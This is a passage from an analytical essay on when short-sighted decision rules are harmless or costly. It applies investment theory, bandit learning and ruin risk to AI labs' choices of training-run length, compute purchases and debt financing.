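Here s is the decision-maker's current position, including its equipment, knowledge and contracts, a is the choice, and s′ is the position that choice leads to. V is the value of a position if all later choices are good ones, and β is the weight on the next period, equal to 1/(1 + r). A myopic policy drops the second term, which does no harm if that term is the same for every choice available today. In the three-period example the term differs between choices, because each unit of research produces 2 units of later output.

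### Where ignoring the future costs nothing

In the simplest case, choices made in one period don't affect later ones. A company with spare server time today, for example, should run whichever jobs pay most if its choice won't affect tomorrow's capacity or customers.

Buying equipment that lasts for years takes little more foresight, provided the owner can sell it at any time for the going price. In this case, according to Arrow's *Optimal Capital Policy with Irreversible Investment* (1966), a firm should keep buying until the last unit earns just enough to cover the interest on its price, its wear, and any fall in the price of new equipment. For example, if a chip costs $30,000 and will lose 30 percent of its value this year, and the firm needs a return of 8.5 percent, the chip has to earn $11,550 this year. The firm has to forecast the resale price in the near future, but it doesn't need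 its own forecast of demand in five years, because it can sell the chip before then.

A common mistake is to treat a positive present value as enough reason to buy now. If a machine will earn little this year and much more later, buying it now may be better than never buying it, but buying it next year is better still. Arrow points out that the myopic rule is right because the firm can postpone the purchase.

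The third case is an investor who repeatedly divides wealth among assets and values wealth by its logarithm. Final wealth is the starting amount multiplied by each period's growth factor, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

ln W(T) = ln W(0) + ln G(1) + ln G(2) + … + ln G(T)

Each portfolio choice affects only its own term, so the investor can maximise the terms one at a time. *Consumption-investment under alternative stochastic-integral conventions* (2026) restates the result for an investor who also spends along the way. The best portfolio still depends only on current investment opportunities.

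This remains true when the investor doesn't know the average return and has to learn it from prices. *Learning and Portfolio Decisions for HARA Investors* (2015) shows that a logarithmic investor uses the current best estimate of the average return as if it were the true figure. Investors with most other attitudes to risk also adjust for what they expect to learn, although the adjustment disappears as their final date approaches. But all of these investors see the same prices whatever they hold. If they had to buy an asset to learn about it, a myopic policy would no longer be safe even for a logarithmic investor.

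### What a myopic decision-maker fails to learn

Suppose a lab has a reliable method that earns 0.5 a month. An untested method has a 30 percent chance of working, and would earn 1 a month if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A one-month trial would show whether it works. The trial earns 0.3 on average, 0.2 less than the reliable method, but it gives the lab a 30 percent chance of earning an extra 0.5 in every later month, an average gain of 0.15 a month.

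This trial is worthwhile at any discount rate below 0.15/0.2, or 75 percent a month, according to Tannira and Bettencourt's formula for such trials. A myopic lab never runs it. At 5 percent a month, the trial would be worthwhile even if the reliable method earned almost 0.9.

A lab that tries every option once can still end up always choosing a worse one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) repeats a classic example in which someone samples two options once each, and by bad luck the better option yields 0 and the worse one yields 1. Someone who then always picks the option with the best average so far will choose the worse one forever, because its average stays above 0 while the better option, never tried again, keeps its average of 0.

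In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when the myopic rule fails, for problems with a finite number of possibilities. It fails because of what they call a decoy, a false belief that the results of acting on it never contradict. Suppose a lab's current method earns 0.5 on average and an alternative would earn 0.8, but the lab believes the alternative would earn 0.3. The current method earns about 0.5 every month, as expected, so the lab never learns that the alternative is better. The rule is safe only if learning the true average of each inferior option is enough to prove that it is inferior. For example, if the lab knew that the two averages added up to 1.3, finding that one was 0.5 would reveal that the other was 0.8.

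Where a decoy exists, the chance of getting stuck permanently is above zero but may be very small. Slivkins and colleagues also found that myopic choice can succeed when circumstances vary enough from one decision to the next, because the variation can lead people to try different options. They add that organisations also run too few trials because present users bear most of the burden, while later users get most of the benefit.

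### Purchases that nobody can undo

Suppose a server costs 100, earns 60 in its first year and 30 in its second, and is then worthless. Ignoring interest, an owner who can resell it for 50 after one year makes a profit of 10. An owner who cannot resell it collects 90 and loses 10. The myopic calculation is the same for both, because it compares first-year earnings of 60 with only the 50 of the purchase price attributed to that year.

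Arrow solved the general problem for a firm that can buy equipment but never sell it. Under the best plan, the firm alternates between following the myopic rule exactly and buying nothing. It stops buying before its need for equipment peaks, while another unit would still cover its current costs. It chooses the stopping point so that the surplus its last unit earns around the peak makes up for the shortfall afterwards. It starts buying again only when its needs have grown back to the level of the stock it owns.

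A firm whose needs never fall can therefore use the myopic rule, even though it can't resell what it buys. The rule fails when a downturn is coming, and years of steady growth beforehand don't reveal the error. Arrow also assumes that the firm knows the future exactly. If it doesn't, postponing a purchase has option value as well, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### Spreading a fixed stock over time

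Another kind of link arises when using something today leaves less for later. In the simplest case, a person has a stock that neither grows nor decays and must decide how much to use in each period. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, an online economics lecture, calls this the cake-eating problem.

Let x be the remaining stock and c the amount used in a period. Suppose the welfare from using c is ln c, so each doubling adds the same amount, and let β be the weight on welfare one period later. Saving one more small unit costs 1/c(t) in welfare now and adds β/c(t+1) in the next period. On the best plan the two are equal, which means that c(t+1) = β × c(t). The amounts used shrink by the same factor each period, and together they must exhaust the stock:

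x = c + βc + β²c + … = c/(1 − β)

So c = (1 − β)x. In every period, the best plan uses the fraction 1 − β of whatever remains.

At a discount rate of 5 percent, β is 0.952 and the person uses 4.8 percent of the remaining stock each period, leaving 61 percent of the original stock after ten periods. At 25 percent, the person uses a fifth of the remaining stock each period and has 11 percent of the original left after ten periods, but still never runs out. A myopic person uses the whole stock in the first period and has nothing afterwards, which is infinitely bad if welfare is logarithmic.

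The damage from short-sightedness depends on how quickly extra use loses its value within a period. If η measures this, as in the Ramsey rule, and β is the discount factor, QuantEcon gives the best fraction of the remaining stock to use each period as 1 − β^(1/η). With a 5 percent discount rate and an η of 2, that fraction is 2.4 percent. It approaches 100 percent as η approaches zero. If the tenth unit used this year is worth as much as the first, anyone with a positive discount rate should use everything at once. Myopia about a fixed stock is therefore harmful only when there is some reason to spread its use over time.

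Tannira and Bettencourt show that in the logarithmic case, the best fraction is still 1 − β if the unused part of the stock grows at any constant rate. The person has to decide how much the future matters, but doesn't have to forecast growth.

This problem also shows why outsiders find it hard to tell a short horizon from impatience. Someone who doesn't discount but plans only five periods ahead will use a fifth of the stock now. If they make a new five-period plan every period, they will use a fifth of the remainder each time, exactly like someone with an endless horizon and a discount rate of 25 percent. The remedies differ, though, because the first person needs a longer plan and the second needs to care more about later periods.

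### The risk of ruin

Suppose a company can earn 10 a year safely, or 12 a year by a method with a 5 percent chance each year of closing the company for good. A manager who looks at one year at a time takes the risk every year. Over 20 years, the safe method earns 200, while the risky one earns 154 on average. With no end date, the risky method is better only at a discount rate above 25 percent.

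A poor choice of objective can lead to ruin even when the decision-maker plans ahead. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) discusses a gambler who can bet repeatedly on a coin that is slightly more likely to win than to lose. To maximise expected wealth, the gambler must bet everything each time. If the chance of winning is 55 percent, expected wealth grows almost sevenfold over 20 bets, but the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 156,000. Planning all 20 bets together would not help, because betting everything still gives the highest expected final wealth. A gambler who instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a rule known as the Kelly criterion, bets 10 percent of current wealth each time and never loses it all, even though this policy also considers only one bet at a time. Companies face a similar problem when they decide how much compute to contract for.

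Wang (2026), in *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings*, models a start-up whose condition is a single score, such as its number of subscribers. The score tends to rise but also fluctuates at random. The company receives a reward if the score reaches an upper limit, the milestone, but closes with nothing if the score falls to a lower limit first. At every moment the entrepreneur chooses among activities that differ in cost, average progress and volatility. The myopic policy always uses the activity with the most average progress per dollar.

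In Wang's numerical example, the limits are 0 and 10 and the reward is 10. The most cost-effective of the three activities is also the most volatile. The best policy uses the safest activity when the score is below about 2.2, an intermediate one up to about 4.3, and the most cost-effective one above that. Safety matters more at low scores because one bad month could close the company. The myopic policy's expected payoff is as much as 7.4 lower than the best policy's. For a company with a score of 0.8, the model's equations imply that the myopic policy reaches the milestone about 17 percent of the time and the best policy about 96 percent.

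Wang proves that the shortfall can come arbitrarily close to the whole reward, whether the lower limit is fixed or the entrepreneur can choose when to give up. This is a worst-case result, with the activities and starting score chosen to make the myopic policy perform as badly as possible, so it doesn't show that myopic start-ups usually do this badly. The model leaves out discounting, on the grounds that a start-up phase typically lasts only a year or two, and assumes that one score captures everything important about the company.

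Riskier activities are sometimes the best choice even near failure. If the two limits are so far apart that the cost of a long effort to reach the milestone would exceed the reward, the best policy at a low score is to use riskier activities.

In other problems, short-sighted choices can do only limited damage. *Stochastic Depletion Problems* (2008) studies problems in which a decision-maker gradually uses up a stock under uncertainty, and proves that the myopic policy earns at least half as much as the best one. One condition is that rewards do not rise over time. This would exclude most AI forecasts, in which the same resources become more valuable as the technology improves.

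### Long plans built on bad forecasts

Looking further ahead can also make a decision worse. Suppose the three-period lab expects each unit of research to add 1 to later output, but each unit actually adds 0.4. The lab then collects 0 + 14 + 14 = 28, which is 2 less than a lab that ignored the future.

Electricity system operators have a standard way to limit this kind of error, called rolling-horizon planning. They plan a short stretch ahead, carry out only the first step, and replan when new data arrive. *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling* (2025) explains that they do this because long plans take too long to compute and forecasts become unreliable further ahead.

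de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design*, simulated batteries that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. With a very short horizon, the planner misses coming price changes. With a very long one, it acts on forecasts that are mostly wrong. The best horizon became shorter as forecasts became less certain, for every type of battery. The type still matters, because a fast battery can finish a trade before the forecasts go bad, while slower storage, such as hydrogen, needs a longer plan and suffers more from its errors.

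A plan is long enough when nothing that happens after its last date could change today's best decision. *How long is long enough?* (2024) calls such a plan a forecast horizon. In the three-period example, a two-period plan is too short, no matter how often the lab revises it.

Jiang and colleagues explain mathematically why a shorter plan can win. They consider a planner that estimates from limited data how its actions affect the world, and then acts as if the estimates were exact. If H is the planning horizon and T the true one, both in periods, their upper limit on the loss simplifies to

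loss ≤ R × [ (T − H) + 2H²ε ]

where R is the largest possible reward per period and ε measures estimation error. The first term is the cost of looking too short a distance ahead. The second is the cost of trusting bad estimates, and it grows with the square of the horizon. If ε were fixed, the horizon with the lowest limit would be 1/(4ε), or T if that is shorter. Since ε falls roughly with the square root of the amount of data, a planner would need about four times as much data to justify looking twice as far ahead.

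A longer horizon also increases the number of policies that could be best, which makes it easier to choose one that only fits chance patterns in the data. A problem with 10 situations and 2 actions in each allows 1,024 policies. If the rewards are known, only one of these can be best over a one-period horizon, but at least 256 could be best over a long enough horizon, depending on how actions lead from one situation to another. Jiang and colleagues tested their theory on 1,000 randomly generated problems of this size, where the true horizon was about 100 periods. With little data, planning over a shorter horizon produced better results, and the best horizon tended to grow as the data increased.

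More recent AI systems show the same pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict the results of its actions in simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and makes a new plan at every step. On all four tasks tested, the system performed best when it planned between 6 and 14 steps ahead. Planning 20 steps ahead reduced performance on three of the tasks by 9 to 86 percent compared with the usual 6-step plan, and took more than three times as much computation.

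These results apply to planners that treat their forecasts as facts. A planner that allowed correctly for the error in each forecast would not do worse, on average, by looking further ahead, apart from the extra computation, because it would give little weight to what it could hardly predict. Few companies or governments can do this well, so short plans with frequent revisions are often a sensible substitute. But revising a plan improves only the steps that remain and cannot undo the first one.

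### Which of these conditions AI development meets

Some decisions at an AI company come close to the cases where short-sightedness is harmless. Nobody can store an hour of compute, so the fixed-stock problem does not apply to it, although other inputs to AI may behave more like a stock. Renting cloud capacity by the hour resembles Arrow's reversible investment, but a contract for several years does so only if the company can sublet the capacity at a good price. A company that buys compute based only on its current needs will look well managed as long as demand for compute keeps rising, and its mistake will show only if demand falls.

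Research has a stronger effect on later periods, because its benefits arrive with later models. A company that judges capability and safety research by this quarter's revenue will do too little of both. A company that looks one model ahead may fund capability research but still neglect safety work whose benefits come after that model.

Another serious problem is that a lab gets little evidence about the alternatives if it always extends whichever method currently performs best. With safety methods, good results on today's models may be what one would expect whether or not the method will work on much stronger ones, so a method that will fail later can still look promising. In that case, more results of the same kind cannot settle the question, and the lab needs a different kind of test.

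AI development also includes irreversible steps. A company can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and nobody can recover from extinction. Unlike the logarithmic investor's choices, a lab's choices change later opportunities, so the investor is a poor guide here.

Forecasts of AI progress are so uncertain that a detailed ten-year schedule of training runs would be mostly guesses. This favours short, frequently revised plans for decisions that a lab can change, such as how it divides its compute. But before a launch that might cause a catastrophe, the lab has to consider the long-run consequences, even if it can predict them only roughly.

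## When to start a training run

A lab that wants a new model by a certain date has to choose when to start training it. Waiting lets the lab buy better chips and use better methods, but leaves less time for training. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated the best compromise in *The longest training run*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The best compromise depends on how fast chips and methods improve and how fast budgets grow.

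### Why the best run lasts 1/g years

Suppose a lab has a fixed budget, spends all of it on chips the day training starts, and must finish by date T. Chips improve steadily, so a dollar spent at time S buys H(S) = H₀e^(gS) of computation per year, where g is the rate of improvement. The chips then run for T − S years. By the deadline, each dollar has bought

F = H(S) × (T − S)

Delaying the start has two effects. Better chips raise F at a rate of g × H(S) × (T − S), and lost running time lowers it at a rate of H(S). The lab should keep waiting while the first effect is larger, and start when the two are equal, which happens when g × (T − S) = 1. The best length is therefore

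L = T − S = 1/g

In the data that Sevilla and colleagues used, chips delivered about 32 percent more computation per dollar each year. At that rate, g is 0.281 and the best run lasts about 3.6 years.

The rate of progress acts here as a discount rate on early work. Chips bought L years before the deadline are worse than chips bought on the day itself by a factor of e^(−gL), so

F = H(T) × L × e^(−gL)

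This is the present value of Tannira and Bettencourt's steadily growing reward at a discount rate of g, so the best length is again 1/g. With g at 0.281, each year earlier that the lab starts makes all the work in the run count for about 25 percent less. This reduction comes from doing the early work with worse tools, so it applies even to a lab that doesn't discount at all.

An ordinary discount rate adds to g, the rate of progress, and so shortens the best training run. If the budget earns 8.5 percent a year until the lab spends it, the best length falls from 3.6 years to 2.8. At the faster rates of progress that Epoch AI now uses, the same return shortens the best run by only about two weeks.

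A training run loses little compute if it is moderately longer or shorter than the best length. A run half as long as the best one still gets 82 percent of the maximum compute, and one twice as long gets 74 percent.

### How the estimate has changed

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, which has the same effect as having more compute. Budgets grow too. The three improvements multiply, so their growth rates add up, and the best length becomes

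L = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the subscripts stand for hardware, software (methods and data) and investment. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues put software progress at 0.541, or about 1.7x a year, based on older measurements from image recognition. They put budget growth at 1.03, or about 2.8x a year. With all three growing, the best run lasts 6.5 months, a figure they corrected in 2023.

| What improves | Rates used | Best length |
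|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2022 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 2022 | 14.6 months |
| Hardware and budgets | 2022 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budgets | 2022 | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips joining the run (added May 2026) | 2022 | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and software | 2025 | 8.6 months |

*Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (Emberson and Edelman, 2025) updated the limit on training time for the case where both hardware and software improve. The limit fell from about 15 months to about 9, almost entirely because the paper used a newer estimate of software progress, 3x a year instead of 1.7x. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It also found that the largest language models' training time had grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around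 May 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so labs that reach the limit will need to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

The 2025 update left out rising budgets because a lab can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. This is correct if only hardware and budgets grow. The lab can spend later money on a run it has already started, so it has no reason to wait for that money, and the best length returns to 1/g_H, or 3.6 years.

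The case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026 shows that budgets matter again if the lab has to choose its methods at the start. Chips that arrive halfway through then use the old methods too, so a later start makes all of them more productive. Writing G for g_H + g_I, the best length solves

(1 + g_S/G) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I/G²) × (e^(GL) − 1) = 1

With no software progress, this reduces to g_H × L = 1. With the 2022 rates, the full equation gives 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 if budgets are constant. The 2025 estimate of 8.6 months should therefore probably be lower too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year, and if budgets grow at that rate, the 2025 estimate falls to about 6.4 months.

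### Whether labs behave this way

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023), which came out of a mentoring programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, compared the model with real training runs. Of the 746 runs in Epoch AI's datasets, 95 had enough information for the comparison. The longest of these lasted six months, which exceeded only the shortest of the model's limits, which was 5.4 months at the time.

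The evidence for the reasoning behind the limits was weaker. The average run used a type of chip that was 2.54 years old, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. If labs traded length against chip quality, longer runs in any given year should have used worse chips. This pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four runs. Longer runs also got far more compute per dollar, so most labs could apparently have gained by training for longer. Researchers connected with EleutherAI, an open research group, said that they did not plan around future chips because new generations are too hard to predict. The post concluded that the model almost certainly does not describe how labs had chosen run lengths.

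Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. The limit can hold even if labs don't calculate the best run length. If many labs start at different times, the most compute-intensive model released in a given quarter will tend to come from the run closest to the best length. Other considerations, such as wanting a model soon or having chips that keep failing, mostly shorten runs, so 1/g can still be an upper limit. The 2023 post accepts that the limits remain plausible.

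Its data are also weak evidence about the leading labs, because the larger runs that it examined separately included any of at least 10^20 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and GPT-4 used about 200,000 times as many. But this defence makes the model less informative, since many other theories would also predict runs shorter than a year. The limit isn't strict either. Epoch AI's list of training times includes OpenAI Five, a game-playing system from 2019 that trained for 296 days, or almost ten months.

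### Deadlines, rented chips and uneven progress

In practice, deadlines move. Elon Musk's Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026 but had not appeared by early December, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese technology article. Musk said his engineers had meanwhile spent six to eight months rewriting their training software. A lab that expects such a delay should start later than its official deadline implies, but few labs can predict their own delays.

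The assumption that the lab buys its chips for one run matters more. If it could instead rent any number of chips for any period, a thousand chips for a day would cost the same as one chip for a thousand days. Compute per dollar would no longer depend on the length of the run, so the lab should wait until the last moment and rent an enormous cluster. In practice, no cloud company has that many spare chips, and doubling the number of chips doesn't always double the speed of training.

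Most large labs fall between these extremes, because they keep using their chips after a run ends. As in Arrow's analysis of equipment that a firm can resell, the lab should charge a run only for the months it uses the chips. If the lab already owns the cluster and won't add to it, hardware progress doesn't affect the best run length, which is 1/g_S, or about 11 months if software improves by 3x a year.

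Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's figures show that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, but it was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Waiting for better hardware therefore brought no benefit during the flat period but a large one just before the new chips arrived. Waiting for a chip that is twice as good is worthwhile if it takes less than half the time remaining. A lab with nine months to its deadline gains by waiting three months for such a chip, because six months on the new chip is worth twelve on the old. It loses by waiting five months, because the remaining four are worth only eight.

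Software progress can also jump. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research at once. A schedule based on the average trend would have been wrong both before and after the jump.

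Sevilla and colleagues think uncertainty favours shorter runs, because a lab that doesn't know what is coming should avoid tying up its money for long.

### Training runs in 2026

Epoch AI's list of run lengths, which stops in July 2025, gives 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 90 for Grok 3. In November 2026, gw wrote that outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months. If run lengths had kept growing 1.4x a year towards Epoch AI's limit, they would now be about seven months.

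Some important runs may be much shorter. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Grok 3 used about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a cluster of the same speed could finish 10^26 FLOP in about 26 days. This suggests that these runs did not need to be long, although Anthropic may have used smaller clusters for longer.

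Estimates of software progress have risen since 2025. Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80 percent range of 2x to 50x. At 10x, a lab would need a tenth as much compute to reach the same capability a year later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16x to 60x, but this is how much less compute later models need each year to match an existing capability.

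The table shows the best run length, recalculated with the 49 percent hardware figure. The last column also assumes that budgets grow 3.5x a year and that new chips are added to the run.

| Software progress per year | Hardware and software | With growing budgets and new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 11.0 months | 7.9 months |
| 3x | 8.0 months | 6.1 months |
| 10x | 4.4 months | 3.7 months |
| 50x | 2.8 months | 2.5 months |

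At 10x, the results are close to the three or four months that outsiders estimate. This supports the model only weakly. If the best length were 8 months, a lab that trained for 3.5 months would still get 77 percent of the maximum compute, so it would have little reason to change.

The 10x figure also probably overstates the benefit of delaying a run. It includes improvements to reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model through trial and reward, and a lab can apply those improvements to a model it has already pretrained. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but IT之家 reports scores on a general capability index of 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1.

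Other gains depend more on the scale of a run than on its date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use. That switch helps large runs far more than small ones, so a lab that waits without buying more compute misses much of the benefit. Epoch AI converts the paper's results to a gain of about 2.2x a year for large runs. At that rate, the best length for a training run would be 10 months.

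AI could push the rate the other way by speeding up research. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes a smaller part of the 2026 acceleration to AI, but considers an avalanche of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027. If software progress reached 100x a year, the best length for a training run would be about 2.4 months. Runs that short would be harder to regulate, because inspectors who visited a data centre every few months could miss one entirely.

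### What the formula leaves out

If the lab could choose any deadline, it would never start training, because compute per dollar would keep rising. The fixed date therefore represents all the reasons not to wait, including lost revenue and the risk that a rival releases first. With growth of 10x a year, moving the deadline three months earlier roughly halves the model's effective compute. The formula can't be used to determine whether three extra months of sales would be worth that loss.

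It also assumes that better methods arrive whether or not anyone trains a model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Labs discover which ones work by finishing large runs, so if every lab waited for better methods, those methods would arrive more slowly.

Fast software progress is a reason to prefer several short runs to one long one. Suppose a lab that already owns a cluster can use eight months for either one long run or two four-month runs, with the second using whatever methods are available by then. If software improves by 10x a year, the second run is equivalent to 8.6 months of computing with today's methods, so the final model is slightly better than the one from the long run. The lab also has a model to sell after four months and can use what it learned from the first run. At 3x a year,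 the second run is equivalent to only 5.8 months, and the lab has to decide whether the early revenue and the lessons justify a weaker final model.

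## How much computing capacity to buy

A training run lasts a few months, but the compute contracts behind it last for years. Anthropic told prospective investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A company that orders too little has to turn customers away or take compute from research, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay its bills.

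### Amodei's bankruptcy argument

In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei explained how Anthropic decides how much compute to buy. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current revenue projected over a full year) had grown about tenfold each year, reaching roughly $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to 10 billion in 2025. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic already had to decide how much compute it would want in 2027.

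A company that expected its revenue to keep growing tenfold each year would order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, and would owe $5 trillion in total. Amodei said that if yearly revenue then reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue could easily fall much further short. If it grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027. If the tenfold growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion. Amodei therefore planned to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, enough for strong growth but not for another two years of tenfold growth.

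This caution comes from uncertainty about when customers would pay for the technology, not from doubts about the technology itself. Amodei expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two. He guessed that trillions in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

A company with revenue of $800 billion and a bill of $1 trillion would still avoid bankruptcy if it had $200 billion in reserve or if investors lent it the difference. Investors might lend the money if revenue was still growing fast, but a company that has just missed its forecast would have trouble persuading them to trust the next one.

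### A worked example

Suppose a company has to order next year's compute now. Each $1 billion of compute earns $1.5 billion if customers want it. There is a 75 percent chance that demand will be $100 billion; otherwise, it will be $50 billion. The company has $10 billion in reserves and will close for good if it loses more than that.

Serving a demand of 50 takes 33.3 units of compute, and serving 100 takes 66.7. Between these amounts, each extra unit costs 1 but earns 1.5 only if demand is high. Buying it raises expected profit if the chance of high demand is above 1/1.5, or 67 percent. At 75 percent, each extra unit adds 0.125 to expected profit, so expected profit is highest at 66.7 units.

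| Compute bought | Profit if demand is 100 | Profit if demand is 50 | Expected profit | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 17.5 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | −10 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | −16.7 | 20.8 | 25% |

A company that buys 60 can just pay its bills if demand is low. Buying another 6.7 adds only 0.8 to expected profit and creates a 25 percent chance of ruin. Under the Kelly criterion, the company would buy only 40. That is probably too cautious, because the criterion treats losing all the reserves as infinitely bad, even though the company would still have a business that could earn money next year.

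The risk of ruin reduces average earnings far more over several years than over one. Suppose the odds are the same every year, and the owners take out any profit and restore the reserves to 10 after a loss, but nobody rescues a company that can't pay. Over ten years, buying 60 every year earns 200 on average, while buying 66.7 earns about 79 because the company has only a 6 percent chance of surviving the decade. With no end date, buying 66.7 is better only at a discount rate above 600 percent a year.

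If the company keeps its profits, it can take more risk after a good year. A company that buys 60 when demand turns out to be high finishes with reserves of 40, more than enough to cover a loss of 16.7 the following year. Fast growth can make those reserves too small. If both levels of demand triple, the most profitable purchase rises to 200 and the possible loss to 50, which is more than the reserves can cover. A company growing tenfold a year may never build adequate reserves, because each order is larger than everything it has earned before.

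Limited liability changes the choice for shareholders, who can lose only the 10 they have in the company. Over a single year, buying 66.7 gains them 0.75 × 33.3 − 0.25 × 10 = 22.5 on average, compared with 20 from buying 60. Part of this gain is at the expense of creditors, who lose 6.7 if demand is low. But ruin costs shareholders the profits of every later year. If the company could otherwise continue indefinitely, they would prefer 66.7 only at a discount rate above 200 percent. Limited liability therefore encourages over-buying mainly when shareholders think the company has only one chance, for example because they expect whoever has the most compute next year to win the whole market.

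Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest. If the company borrows the full 66.7 and lenders expect a 25 percent chance of losing 6.7, they need about 3.3 percent in extra interest to break even. The company pays this extra interest only when demand is high, and its expected cost equals the advantage that limited liability gave shareholders.

A cancellable contract may be better than any purchase in the table. Suppose the company orders 33.3 outright and reserves another 33.3 at a price of 1.1 per unit, payable only if it uses them. It then earns 30 if demand is high and 16.7 if demand is low, an average of 26.7 with no risk of ruin. It could pay up to 1.33 per reserved unit and still match the expected profit from buying 66.7 outright. A supplier with no other customers for the chips would have to charge 1.33 to break even, so only suppliers who can rent the chips to someone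 else can afford to charge less.

### What lenders charge

AI companies finance much of their compute with outside capital. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified almost $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

Most of the debt pays for chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the deal, will cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. Other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centres, with similar support from Google. The first lease on the buildings at one of them, Lake Mariner, lasts ten years.

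| Debt | Amount ($bn) | Interest | Supplier's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, repaid first | 6 | 1 point above US government bonds | Broadcom |
| Chips, repaid first | 24 | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| Chips, repaid last | 4.5 | 8.5% | None |
| Lake Mariner data centre | 3.2 | 7.75% | Google, in part |

These rates cover what lenders could earn on safe bonds, plus compensation for the chance that a borrower defaults and the equipment sells for too little to repay the loan. Epoch AI thinks lenders to Lake Mariner are also allowing for construction delays. The gap of 2.75 percentage points between the backed and unbacked chip debt reflects both Broadcom's promise and the right to be repaid first, so the promise alone accounts for less than the full gap.

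Suppose, for illustration, that the unbacked lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, and would accept 5.75 percent interest if there were no such risk. The gap would then correspond to a risk of default of about 4 percent a year, or 19 percent over five years. The lenders' own estimate may be lower, because they also want a reward for bearing risk.

Shareholders usually require a higher return than lenders because lenders have first claim on the company's money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers a return of about 8.5 percent on Anthropic's riskier debt fair compared with other bonds, but thinks the debt is a much worse investment than the shares.

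For short-lived equipment, these differences in interest matter less than demand. Repaying 100 over five years takes 23.6 a year at 5.75 percent and 25.4 at 8.5 percent, which is 8 percent more. Losing half its customers would halve the company's revenue. Interest matters more for buildings. Repaying 100 over ten years takes 14.7 a year at 7.75 percent, compared with 10 a year without interest.

Lenders have no reason to charge for harm to outsiders unless the borrower might have to pay for it. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, earns $12 billion a year after running costs, and pays $8.5 billion a year for its financing, leaving the owner $3.5 billion a year. If the models trained there carry a 0.1 percent chance each year of doing $10 trillion of damage to other people, the expected damage is $10 billion a year and the project makes society worse off. Legal liability would correct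 only part of this, because a court can't collect more than the company and its insurers have.

Extinction has even less effect on interest rates. A lender that fully accounted for a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction would charge only about 0.1 percentage points more interest, since the most it can lose is the loan. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Financing costs also leave out benefits to outsiders, such as the value of new cures to patients. A government that takes its discount rate from the Ramsey rule still has to count these harms and benefits separately.

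### How quickly chips and models lose value

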